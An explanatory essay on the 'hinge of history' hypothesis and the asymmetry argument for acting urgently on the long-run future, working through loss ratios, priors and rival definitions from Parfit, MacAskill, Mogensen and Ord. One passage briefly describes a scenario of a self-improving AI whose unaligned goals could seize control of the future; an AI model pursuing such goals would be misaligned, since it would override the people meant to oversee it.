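# The asymmetry argument for acting urgently in case now is the hinge of history

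## What does it mean to say that we may live at the hinge of history?

The hinge of history is a hypothetical period in which people can do more to shape the long-run future than at any other time. The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that this period is now. Philosophers disagree about how likely that is. Defenders of the asymmetry argument think that people who want the distant future to go well should act urgently even if the hypothesis is probably false, because failing to act urgently at the hinge would be much worse than acting urgently at another time.

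Nearly everyone in the debate starts from longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is one of the top moral priorities. Longtermists reason that future people count as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people alive today can affect how their lives go. Strong longtermism holds that an action's value depends mainly on its effects on the very long-run future.

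The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and that the part of moral theory about future generations therefore matters most. He introduced the phrase in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), writing, "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit observed that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, he wrote, humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period", and its descendants could spread through the galaxy.

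Parfit went further in a June 2015 talk, which the Oxford Union (2015), a debating society, later put online. He said it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. In that case, only humans could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation that lasted for billions of years, with lives much better than most people have now. The present might then be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because "we could blow it, we could end it".

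William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, took up the idea in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, posted on 3 September 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill was struck by how often longtermists also believed the hinge hypothesis. He thought many of those he knew would give it a credence above 30 per cent for the present century. Neither view follows from the other. Someone can think that the long-run future matters most and also that people in a later century will be better placed to shape it, in which case it may be sensible to save on their behalf. The forum's reference entry, *Hinge of history*, lists Parfit, the philosopher Toby Ord and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky among those who have endorsed the hypothesis outright.

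The post grew into *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), a chapter for a volume on Parfit's legacy. In it, MacAskill remarked that Parfit asserted the claim in his books without arguing for it. The Oxford talk contains one short argument: a large asteroid could end human history, but people who had settled several planets would be safe from many such dangers, so the time before they spread out is the most dangerous. MacAskill wanted to state the claim precisely enough to test it, and judged it quite unlikely to be true.

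### Two pictures of a decisive time

MacAskill finds two worldviews behind the hypothesis. The older is that we live in the time of perils, a limited period of unusually high extinction risk that will be followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the term in 1994. He imagined that on many planets an intelligent species discovers the laws of nature and quickly gains the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do with that power and survive, while others perish.

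On this view, the period began with nuclear weapons, and synthetic biology may soon add new pathogens capable of killing everyone. The period will end within a few centuries, when wisdom has caught up with technology or people have settled enough planets that no single disaster can kill them all. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) develops this view in the most detail. Mogensen notes in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that Ord particularly emphasizes the claim that nuclear weapons made human-caused risks to survival greater than natural ones for the first time.

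But high risk alone does not make the present a hinge. If the risk will be higher still in some later century, that century may matter more. If it stays high forever, some later disaster will probably destroy humanity anyway, so saving it from this century's dangers achieves much less. And a danger that nobody could reduce would be, as MacAskill puts it, of historical interest only. The time of perils supports the hinge hypothesis only if work on extinction risk does an unusual amount of good per unit of effort now, perhaps because so few people are doing it.

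The other picture is value lock-in, an event after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In their scenario, somebody builds an AI system that can improve its own intelligence, and each improvement makes it better at producing the next. Within days or weeks it might surpass all of humanity combined. It could then use the resources of the accessible universe for whatever goals it had. Human preferences would determine the future only if its makers had managed to align those goals with human values. The 2019 post also gives a more general version, which MacAskill credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. In this version, lock-in happens when people learn to engineer the values and motivations of the next generation, whether through AI, genetic engineering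 or advanced brainwashing.

These pictures differ in how long someone could wait before acting. A time of perils might last several centuries, so a person who waited fifty years could still act during it. With lock-in, almost everything that matters for the fate of the universe happens within a few decades or a century, and afterwards there is little left to influence. MacAskill grants that people who live before the lock-in could still make a difference by preventing an earlier extinction or shaping the values of those who will be alive when it happens.

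### Spending now or investing

MacAskill defines the hypothesis as he does because it has a practical use. People who want to improve the long-run future can act urgently, by spending money, effort and political capital on it now, or patiently, by investing their resources or building a movement so that they or their successors can do more later. The 2019 post calls the patient strategies "buck-passing", a term not meant as an insult.

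MacAskill thinks longtermists should start with a presumption in favour of investing. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries gives up only a tiny proportion of the future we could hope to influence. Meanwhile, a fund earning a real return of 5 per cent a year would grow about 17,000-fold over two centuries.

Everyone else grows richer too, so MacAskill gives a second figure to allow for this. If the rate of return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of that economy rises about sevenfold in 200 years. With returns at 5 per cent and growth at 4, the world economy itself becomes about 2,550 times larger, so most of the fund's 17,000-fold growth only keeps pace with it. Which figure matters to a donor depends on what the money is for. If the price of influence rises with the world's wealth, as it presumably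 does when rival groups compete for the same politicians or talented staff, the sevenfold figure is more relevant. Both figures assume two centuries of steady returns and trustees who neither lose the money nor change its purpose.

Living at the hinge of history could overturn the presumption. If present opportunities are good enough, a small sum spent today does more good than a much larger sum spent in 2226.

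### Influentialness and pivotal times

In his 2019 post, MacAskill calls one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second, provided the recipient must spend it directly rather than invest it. In the later chapter, he defines a time's influentialness as the expected good one can do by directly spending a unit of resources at that time.

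He ties this to a model by the economist Philip Trammell. If a philanthropist spends a sum *x* at time *t*, the expected good is *s*(*t*) × *u*(*x*), where *u* describes how returns diminish as spending rises and *s*(*t*) is a scale factor for the opportunities available at that time. Influentialness is this scale factor, which Trammell called "hingeyness", a word MacAskill thought sounded too unserious. The growth of invested money is considered separately from *s*(*t*). This is because, if investments reliably compound, an earlier generation can always do more good than a later one by saving and handing over a larger sum.

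Influentialness is measured per unit of resources, so a century can be eventful without being influential. More may have happened in the twentieth century than in the seventeenth, but the seventeenth had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have had more effect then. It also doesn't matter whether anyone used the opportunity. MacAskill imagines a person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have talked him out of politics, but chose not to. By this definition, that person was highly influential even though they changed nothing.

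How influential a time is depends heavily on what people know. Suppose a hunter-gatherer had the chance to shape the entire future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill says that this person lived at a pivotal time, which is a time when people can change the long-run future whether or not they know it. But the time was not influential, because nobody then could have turned resources into large amounts of expected good. We too might live at a highly pivotal time but be so bad at predicting the effects of our actions, or so wrong about what is valuable, that we would do better to pass our resources on to wiser people at a less pivotal time.

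A person's influence also depends on which opportunities they can reach. Even if the best opportunities to safeguard the future exist today, a farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic cannot reach them. Strictly speaking, then, influentialness is a property of a person at a particular time, so a donor has to ask who should receive the money as well as when.

We calculate "expected good" from what we know now, even for people who will live centuries from now and know far more than we do. MacAskill explains this with a standard calculation of the value of information. Suppose you have a 60 per cent chance of choosing the right use for a unit of resources, worth 1 if you are right and 0 if you are wrong, and you think some future person would have an 80 per cent chance. Passing the resources on raises the expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, so you should be willing to give up as much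 as 0.2 to do it. The same method applies when the options themselves may change. If your best option is worth 1, and a future person has an even chance of finding one worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the expected value of waiting is 1.25, so you should wait. If the chance of finding the better option is only 10 per cent, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.65, so you should use the resources now.

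Andreas Mogensen, also a philosopher at Oxford, has found gaps in this definition. If the probabilities are ours, it is hard to see why the ignorance of people in 1600 should have made them less influential, as MacAskill says it did, since we know which of their possible actions would have turned out well. Mogensen suggests using the beliefs of a person in 1600 to work out what that person would have chosen if trying to do the most good, and then using our beliefs to value the choice.

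The boundary between direct spending and investment is harder to draw. Money in a fund is clearly invested, and money paid out to reduce a present danger is clearly spent. Movement-building falls somewhere between them, and it is one of the main things MacAskill has in mind when he recommends patience. He counts time spent recruiting fellow altruists as investment. Yet he treats the chance to shape a society's values for a long time, for example through religious institutions, as a possible exception to his claim that people in 1600 had poor direct opportunities. Investment can't be defined as whatever aims at a benefit in the distant future, because everything a longtermist does would then count as investment, leaving no choice between investing and spending.

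### Parfit's hinge and MacAskill's

Parfit and MacAskill mean slightly different things by the hinge of history. For Parfit, it is the period when humanity's survival is most in doubt. MacAskill tests the hypothesis that we are among the most influential people ever (in the top million, say) out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He says that he is not trying to interpret Parfit.

MacAskill's version assumes a large future population, so anyone who knew it to be true would know that humanity will not die out for a very long time. As Mogensen points out, they would then have no reason to hurry about preventing extinction, whereas the hinge in Parfit's sense is when preventing extinction is most urgent. MacAskill has a partial answer. He thinks Parfit would have accepted that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, then we are among the most influential people of all. Mogensen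 prefers to change the hypothesis so that only the expected number of future people is astronomical, which someone can believe while also fearing that extinction is near. That seems better for deciding how to act, since survival is one of the things the action is supposed to affect. The hypothesis is then that action can do most to shape the long-run future now, with the outcome left open.

Parfit and MacAskill also differ over how long "now" lasts. Parfit spoke of the next few centuries, whereas MacAskill asks about people alive today. MacAskill chose the narrower window deliberately, because a donor has reason to save whether the most influential time is a century or a thousand years away. So even if Parfit is right about the next few centuries, a patient donor could still be right to wait until later in them.

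These are only some of the proposed meanings. In *When and What Is the “Hinge of History”?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six definitions from philosophers, futurists and activists and added a new one based on decision theory. They judged the definitions by three criteria: whether a definition puts human agency at the centre, whether it is relevant to decisions, and what it implies for the use of resources. None fully met all three. They concluded that attempts to make the metaphor precise either stay vague or give no guidance that anyone could act on, and they doubt that the case for strong action needs the concept.

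A definition can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the hinge is the period of highest extinction risk, then a period when an unstoppable disaster was approaching would qualify, even though nobody could change the outcome. Defining the hinge by influentialness takes human agency into account, but it relies on an unclear distinction between spending and investing.

A donor may need only a narrower comparison. MacAskill accepts that no one today can use influence in the distant past, or influence a million years from now if resources certainly cannot last that long. He therefore also considers the narrower hypothesis that we are among the most influential of the people who will live over the next thousand years. But he is wary of treating a thousand years as a firm limit, because a fund that lasted longer might come to hold a significant fraction of the world's wealth. Even a very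 small chance of that could have great expected value.

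## How does the asymmetry argument work?

People who can't tell whether now is the hinge of history can make two mistakes. They can act patiently when the hinge is now, which is a missed hinge, or act urgently when it comes later, which is a false alarm. The asymmetry argument has a premise about each:

1. A missed hinge would be a catastrophe, because it could make human extinction much more likely or cost humanity a flourishing future.
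2. A false alarm would do far less harm, because people would still have a long time, perhaps millions of years, to build up resources for the real hinge.

Defenders of the argument conclude that it is prudent to act as if now is the hinge, even for someone who thinks the hinge hypothesis is less than 50 per cent likely to be true.

The case for the first premise starts from what "hinge" means. If now is the hinge, no later opportunity will be as good. Later opportunities could also be much worse. Humanity might go extinct before anyone spends the savings, which would then do no good. Or civilisation might already be heading for something close to the best possible future by the time the money is spent, leaving little to improve. Each pound might then do a hundredth or a thousandth of the good it could have done earlier.

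The second premise is less obvious, as defenders admit. If the hinge is a thousand or a million years away, saving today probably does little for the people who will live through it, because money and movements are so hard to preserve for that long. People who spend heavily for a decade, or even a century, also have time to notice that nothing decisive has happened and start saving. The premise looks weakest if the hinge is only a few decades away and they have used up most of their money and political capital by then.

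### Comparing the losses

The argument becomes easier to test with the two choices and the two possibilities in a table.

| | The hinge is now | The hinge comes later |
|---|---|---|
| Act urgently | No loss | False alarm: lose F |
| Act patiently | Missed hinge: lose M | No loss |

Each loss is the difference between what you achieve and what you would have achieved by making the other choice in the same circumstances.

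Let *p* be your credence that the hinge is now, so that your credence that it comes later is 1 − *p*. If you act patiently, you have a probability *p* of losing M, so your expected loss is *p*M. If you act urgently, your expected loss is (1 − *p*)F. Acting urgently is better when *p*M is greater than (1 − *p*)F. Adding *p*F to both sides gives *p*(F + M) > F, and so the condition is:

*p* > F / (F + M)

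The right-hand side is the threshold credence. If M is 100 and F is 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the hinge is now should act urgently, since their expected loss is 4.5 if they do and 10 if they don't. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and they should act on whichever possibility they think is likelier. If a false alarm were the worse mistake, with F at 100 and M at 5, they would have to be more than 95 per cent sure that the hinge is now before acting urgently.

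Only the ratio of the losses matters, so nobody has to put a value on the whole future. Someone with a credence of 1 per cent that now is the hinge should act urgently only if they think a missed hinge is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 999 times. The premises are too vague to show whether the ratio is high enough. "Far less harm" could describe a ratio of 20 to 1 or of 10,000 to 1, and someone with a credence of 1 per cent should act patiently in the first case and urgently in the second.

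M is easy to overestimate because it includes only the value that depends on your choice, not all the value that extinction would destroy. Suppose the long-run future is worth a million units, and a donor's spending now would reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. Then M is 100. If the donor could still do some good later by saving the money instead, M is less than 100.

The table simplifies the choice, since donors can divide their money and F may be very different for a hinge thirty years away than for one thirty thousand years away. The table also leaves out past hinges, because nobody today can use them, so the present counts as the hinge if no future time is better.

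### Acting on a claim without believing it

Someone who acts urgently on a credence of 10 per cent still thinks the hinge hypothesis is probably false. They can accept everything a sceptic says against it and still act urgently, provided their credence stays above the threshold. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. For example, a regulator may keep a drug off the market because it might be poisonous, while thinking it is probably safe.

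The difference affects what people do next. With M at 100 and F at 5, the person with a credence of 10 per cent faces an expected loss of 4.5 by acting urgently, so they should be willing to give up as much as 4.5 units to learn for certain whether now is the hinge. Someone already certain would give up nothing. The doubter also has a reason to keep looking for signs of a false alarm, which matters because the second premise relies partly on people noticing their mistake in time to start saving. They would be less likely to notice if acting as if now is the hinge gradually persuaded them that it was.

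The phrase "act as if" can also suggest more than the argument supports. Someone certain that now is the hinge might keep no savings, while someone with a credence of 10 per cent might keep some in case the hinge comes later. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) argues that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. When a commenter put the asymmetry argument to him, he agreed that missing the hinge is the worse mistake and that a credence below 50 per cent can justify significant action. He added, as what he called a minor quibble, that he would not act as if the hypothesis were true in every respect, because savings that had compounded until a later hinge might do a great deal of good.

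### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, the leading sceptic about the hinge hypothesis, has himself defended the principle that high stakes can outweigh a low credence. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, which he wrote with Vallinder and colleagues, applies the principle to a dispute about rational choice. Causal decision theorists think you should do whatever is likely to cause a good outcome, while evidential decision theorists think you should do whatever provides strong evidence that one will occur.

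Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about the following case. You may take both box A and box B, or box B alone. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. A highly reliable predictor has already put ten doses in box B if she expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the contents are already fixed and box A will save one more person. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, because people who do that almost always find ten doses.

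MacAskill and colleagues recommend hedging if you aren't sure which theory is right. Taking box B alone saves one fewer life than taking both if the causal theory is correct, but about nine more if the evidential theory is correct. With those numbers in the formula, you should take box B alone as long as your credence in the evidential theory is above about 10 per cent. They also argue that the universe probably contains many people so similar to you that your choice is evidence of what they will choose. This raises the stakes on the evidential theory but not on the causal one, since your choice doesn't cause theirs. If a thousand of them faced the same boxes, and their choices always matched yours, the threshold would fall to about 0.01 per cent.

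The argument for hedging uses two versions of the case. In the first, a transparent box contains a stick of gum, and an opaque box contains a million doses if the predictor expected you to take only that box. It seems right to leave the gum. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains another million plus the gum on the same condition. Now it seems right to take both boxes. Yet someone who always followed their preferred theory would make the same choice in both versions. In one study, people were also more likely to take only the opaque box when more was at stake according to the evidential theory.

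However, MacAskill and colleagues recommend hedging when the stakes are much higher on one hypothesis and your credences in the two "aren't very different". They don't say how much the credences can differ, though in two of their examples the less likely theory has a credence of 10 per cent. The formula for the threshold credence has no such limit, so any credence above zero can justify acting urgently if M is large enough compared with F.

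In 2019 MacAskill put his credence in the hinge hypothesis at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, a range he called "very made-up and very unstable". A credence of 0.1 per cent is very different from one of 99.9 per cent, so a person can accept the Wager and still doubt that the same reasoning works for the hinge. In his later chapter, MacAskill writes that we have no good theoretical understanding of how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value.

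In another respect, the asymmetry argument is stronger than the Wager. Someone who is unsure which decision theory is right may be just as unsure how to weigh the theories against one another, and then how to choose between methods of weighing them. MacAskill and colleagues regard this regress as a major challenge and leave open whether people ought to hedge between decision theories at all. The asymmetry argument deals with uncertainty about when the hinge will come, which is uncertainty about the world. People ordinarily handle that kind of uncertainty by considering both how likely each outcome is and how much it matters, as they do when they insure a house that probably won't burn down.

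### Must the stakes be high at the hinge?

Our actions might not matter enormously even if now is the hinge, although defenders of the argument treat it as true by definition that they would. "Most influential" is a comparative term, like "tallest", and the tallest person in a room may be short. In the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill imagines a world where some kind of historical determinism prevents anyone from ever affecting the very long-run future. The most influential time in that world is just the time when people know best how to turn resources into short-run benefits, so missing it would not be a catastrophe.

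The present's lead over other times may also be small. Suppose a unit of resources does 10 units of good if someone spends it now and 9 if someone spends it in any later century. Then now is the hinge in MacAskill's sense, but if savings don't grow, waiting loses only 1 unit of good for every unit of resources saved. If the savings doubled before someone spent them, each unit saved would do 18 units of good, and waiting would be better even though the hinge hypothesis was true.

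The first premise therefore depends on the stronger claim that the present opportunity is large in absolute terms, and so much better than any later one that a bigger sum could not make up for missing it. The time of perils or an approaching value lock-in could make this true. But *p* must then be one's credence in this stronger claim. That credence cannot be higher than one's credence in the hinge hypothesis, and it may be much lower.

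Suppose someone has a 5 per cent credence in the hinge hypothesis, just above the 4.8 per cent threshold. If half of that credence is in cases where the choice makes almost no difference, only 2.5 per cent is left for cases where M is 100. The expected loss is then 2.5 from acting patiently and 4.75 from acting urgently, so this person should act patiently.

### Influentialness already includes the odds

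MacAskill's definition creates another difficulty because it makes influentialness an expected value. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that now is a pivotal time, when a unit of resources would do 10,000 units of good, and that otherwise it would do 1. The influentialness of the present is then 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 101. If the same calculation gives 50 for every later time, now is the most influential time, even though you are 99 per cent sure that it isn't pivotal.

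In that case, MacAskill's definition implies that you should accept the hinge hypothesis rather than give it a credence of 1 per cent. Defenders offer the small chance of huge stakes as a reason to act on a claim you doubt, but under this definition it is a reason to believe the claim. If you then multiplied the good by 1 per cent again because the present probably isn't pivotal, you would be counting the same uncertainty twice. MacAskill does not seem to apply his definition this strictly when he gives his own credence as 0.1 to 1 per cent. He seems to have in mind a question of fact that better evidence could settle.

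The argument is clearest when it is about pivotal times. Whether we can change the long-run future now does not depend on what anyone believes, so you can doubt that we can and still ask what you would lose by ignoring the possibility. The "hinge is now" column then represents the case where now is a pivotal time with more at stake than any later one.

On this reading, M has to reflect how well people would use the opportunity. MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, who had no way of knowing about the opportunity, would have gained nothing by acting urgently. The same problem could affect a donor today. In the earlier example, spending now reduced the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, so M was 100. If the donor has only a one-in-ten chance of choosing a project that works, and the others do nothing, M falls to 10 and the threshold rises from 4.8 to 33 per cent. MacAskill also warns that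 our best-intended efforts could be doing harm if we are mistaken enough about morality. If the expected harm were as great as the expected good, M would be zero and no credence would be high enough to justify acting urgently.

### Short-run good and saving

MacAskill had already accepted part of this reasoning when he first argued against the hinge hypothesis. He wrote in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that longtermists should plausibly still put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hypothesis were true, whether their credence in it was 30 per cent or just 0.1 per cent. He argued that so much depends on the long-run future that even a small chance of living at a time of unusually high extinction or lock-in risk could make work on those risks better, in expectation, than activities with short-run benefits.

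MacAskill calculates in his chapter that if a billion people live in each century for as long as the Earth stays habitable, about 10,000 trillion people are still to come. Suppose a donor can either save a thousand lives today or, if now is the hinge, reduce the chance of losing that whole future by one in a billion. The reduction would be worth 10 million lives. With a credence of 0.1 per cent that now is the hinge, its expected value is 10,000 lives, ten times as many as the donor could save today. The numbers for the donor are invented, but they would have to be much less favourable to reverse the result.

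It is harder to show that acting urgently is better than saving, because a donor who saves is also trying to improve the long-run future. If the hinge comes later, their money may help to prevent extinction then.

The size of the future therefore gives much less support for acting now when the alternative is saving. If there will be ten times as many future people, the losses from a missed hinge (M) and a false alarm (F) both grow about tenfold. M rises from 100 to 1,000, F rises from 5 to 50, and the threshold stays at 4.8 per cent. If the alternative were a short-run benefit worth 5, F would stay at 5 and the threshold would fall to about 0.5 per cent.

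Chappell uses his principle to answer the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. Chappell replies that the hypothesis does not have to be probable to make the expected value of reducing extinction risk very high. But he later explained to a commenter that the high stakes in a 1 per cent possibility could be outweighed or cancelled by others in the remaining 99 per cent. For a donor deciding whether to save money, that 99 per cent includes later hinges. A donor with a credence of 0.1 per cent that now is the hinge might have good reason to prefer work on extinction risk to saving lives today, but should still keep the money invested unless a missed hinge would be more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

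## How likely is it that now is the hinge?

Estimates of the probability that now is the hinge range from one in a million trillion to more than 30 per cent. People disagree about the evidence, but much of the spread comes from their answering different questions. Some ask whether you or I will be among the most influential people ever, while others ask whether this is the most influential century, or whether the hinge falls within the next few centuries. Some figures are also priors, the credences a person should have before considering the evidence, and others are posteriors, those they should have afterwards.

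### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's main argument for a low credence that now is the hinge starts from the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom named. Under this assumption, you begin by treating yourself as a random member of the population. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so before you know anything about a Scot's jokes, the probability that they are among the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million.

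To apply this to influence, MacAskill needs the number of people who will ever live. He puts it at 10,000 trillion (10¹⁶) if everyone stays on Earth. If humanity also settles 0.1 per cent of the hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, and each supports as many people as the Earth, the total is about 10²⁴. The prior probability that you and I are among the million most influential people is then 10⁶ divided by 10²⁴, or one in a million trillion, which is about the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people (10¹⁴) are still to come, the prior is one in 100 million.

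Good evidence can overcome a low prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor give the updated odds. Moving from one in 100 million to one in 10 requires a Bayes factor of about 10 million. By comparison, a randomised trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive".

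MacAskill doubts that the case for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in is anywhere near strong enough. It consists of informal arguments, mostly about events that haven't happened yet, and few outsiders had examined those arguments in depth when he wrote. He sees little reason to give them much more weight than one well-run trial. Even a posterior of 0.1 per cent would require a Bayes factor of about 100,000.

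MacAskill's earlier version, in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, was about centuries and started from a higher prior, one in 100,000. He also estimated the Bayes factor directly. If now were the hinge, we would almost certainly see apparent evidence of it. But people have probably seen such evidence at other times too, such as the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. If they saw it in just one of the last hundred centuries, the chance of seeing it when now is not the hinge is about 1 per cent, and the Bayes factor is 100. That raises the probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the bottom of the range MacAskill gave as his own credence.

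### Why the conclusion looks fishy

Sometimes people should believe very improbable things. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet if you deal the cards face up, you should believe the order you see. But if they come out in perfect sequence, suit by suit, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it is improbable and another explanation, not wildly unlikely itself, would account for what you see.

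We might conclude that now is the hinge of history because we are reasoning badly. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that we are poor judges of historical importance, and that poor judges have a one-in-ten chance of mistaking their own time for the hinge. The probability of reaching the conclusion by mistake is then 1 per cent. If the prior probability that now is the hinge is one in 100 million, a mistake is a million times more likely than the hypothesis being true. These numbers are invented, but they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude for a mistake not to be the more likely explanation.

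MacAskill gives reasons why we might wrongly think that now is the hinge. We can see what is happening around us, but we don't know what technologies and institutions the future will bring, and we take past events for granted. People who want more action on extinction risk, as he does, may also overstate the danger without realising it. The Qin dynasty philosopher Li Si made a similar claim about his own time when he told his ruler that the chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". In 2019 MacAskill also raised the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation. Our descendants might simulate the hinge more often than other periods in order to study it, so anyone who seems to live at the hinge has extra reason to suspect that they are simulated. He was reluctant to rely on this argument and thought it more likely that some of the arguments for living at the hinge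 were weak.

All this depends on the prior. With a prior of 1 per cent instead of one in 100 million, the truth and the mistake in the example above would be equally likely.

### Allowing for early extinction

Mogensen's reply concerns the prior under his version of the hypothesis, in which the future population is astronomical only in expectation. An expected population that is just as large does not mathematically imply a prior that is just as low.

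If you knew that N million people were still to live, your prior for being among the million most influential of them would be 1/N. Since you don't know N, your prior should be the average of 1/N over its possible values, not 1 divided by the average N. Suppose N is equally likely to be a thousand or a million. The average of 1/N is then about 5 in 10,000, almost all of it from the smaller population. Dividing 1 by the average N would give about 2 in a million, which is 250 times lower.

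Mogensen considers a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people from now on, so this possibility alone makes the prior at least one in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

MacAskill's 2019 post had suggested the faulty calculation, and he corrected it in March 2020. His chapter doesn't contain the error, because his version of the hypothesis assumes a vast population and so does have a tiny prior. But someone deciding whether to work on preventing extinction can't assume a vast population.

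One in 77,000 is still low, largely because it is the probability that a particular person is among the million most influential people. If this generation is the last, only a few of its members can be in that million, but all of them live in the most influential generation from now on. For the generation, the same assumption gives a prior of at least 10 per cent. That figure is more useful to a donor deciding when to spend, although it includes cases where nobody can prevent extinction and urgent spending may achieve nothing.

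Counting past people lowers the estimates further. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential of all time is at most one in 100,000. An estimate for the present century that includes past people and averages 1/N correctly is just under 1 per cent, whereas the faulty method gives less than 10⁻¹⁸. Mogensen thinks that the past is mostly irrelevant to a donor. MacAskill also believes that we are more influential than anyone in the past, so he can hardly use past people to argue that we aren't.

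MacAskill's narrower hypothesis, which compares us only with people in the next thousand years, has a much higher prior too. If each of the ten centuries is equally likely, this one has a 10 per cent chance. If "now" means the present decade, the chance is 1 per cent. MacAskill replies that the best arguments for our importance apply equally to the next few centuries, so they don't favour this century over those. This is a good reason not to let those arguments raise the estimate much above 10 per cent, but it isn't a reason to go far below that.

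### Already knowing that we are early

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in 2020 that the surprising thing is how early we are. If 10²⁴ people will ever live, a random one has about a one in 5 trillion chance of being among the first 200 billion, but we already know that we are among them. Perhaps one in twenty of the people born so far is alive today, so living now is not very surprising for someone already known to be early. Nearly all the improbability comes from being early, and sceptics about the hinge have to accept that improbability too unless they doubt that the future will be so large.

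The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). The forum post *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*, which defends the asymmetry argument, summarises his reasoning. Some events, such as humanity's first journeys into space or its first advanced AI, are so momentous that the hinge may well be close to them. We also live close to them, as hardly anyone in a vast future would. This is strong evidence that now is the hinge, perhaps strong enough to cancel most of the effect of the tiny prior.

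Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential people are among the 10 billion who live around the time of these events. If 10¹⁴ people will ever live, a random person has a one-in-10,000 chance of being one of those 10 billion. You are therefore about a thousand times more likely to live at that time if you are among the most influential people than if you aren't. Living at that time raises the probability that you are among the most influential from a prior of one in 100 million to one in 100,000. If 10²⁴ people will ever live, the prior is 10 billion times lower but the evidence is 10 billion times stronger, so the probability is again one in 100,000.

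The size of the future therefore doesn't affect the estimate. Even the figure of one in 100,000 is low mostly because there are only a million places for 10 billion people, and the chance that the hinge is in this period is still 10 per cent. A sceptic who thinks 10 per cent is too high would have to argue about spaceflight, AI and the other events rather than the number of future people. Häggström also warns against being confident about even the basics of reasoning from one's place in a population, which limits how much the base-rate argument can prove.

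The base-rate argument also creates a problem for acting patiently. MacAskill leaves investment out of influentialness because returns that compound reliably would always favour earlier generations. But anyone who finds it incredible that we have exceptional power over the future should find it just as incredible that we could get such power by saving.

### Ord's alternative prior

In the comments under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord wrote that the argument depended mostly on its prior and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Extinction or permanent lock-in would prevent any later event of this kind, so the chance that the first one happens in a given century should fall as we look further ahead. A uniform prior gives the ten-thousandth century from now the same chance as this one.

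Ord assumes that the decisive event has the same unknown chance of happening in every period. If all possible chances are equally plausible at the start, and the event hasn't happened in *n* periods, Laplace's law of succession gives it a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next. Ord prefers 1/(2*n* + 2), which comes from giving more weight to chances near zero or one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the two formulas give about one in 2,000 and one in 4,000 for the next century. But Ord thinks we should measure time by the number of lives lived. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the figures to 5 and 2.5 per cent. He thinks the evidence could easily raise them above 10 per cent.

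MacAskill replied that the method fails for other superlatives. If the first person ever to live had used Laplace's rule, they would have given themselves a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions of others would follow. If exactly three people will ever live, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, which add up to 3/4 rather than 1. The results also depend on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the industrial revolution.

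Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength when the total population is known, but would use it where one event rules out later ones. Another commenter compared the first year anyone was called Steve with the year that had the most Steves. The first Steve probably came early in the history of the name, but the year with the most could be much later. The hinge is a "most", as MacAskill says, but extinction and lock-in are "firsts", and they could decide when the "most" occurs.

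Ord and MacAskill also estimated the probabilities of different claims. Ord estimated the chance that a decisive event will happen this century, while MacAskill estimated the chance that we are the people who can do most about the long-run future. MacAskill pointed out that a lock-in might be coming that only later people could influence. Ord's is closer to the claim that the present is a pivotal time, so anyone using his 5 per cent in the asymmetry argument should reduce it to allow for events that nobody can yet affect.

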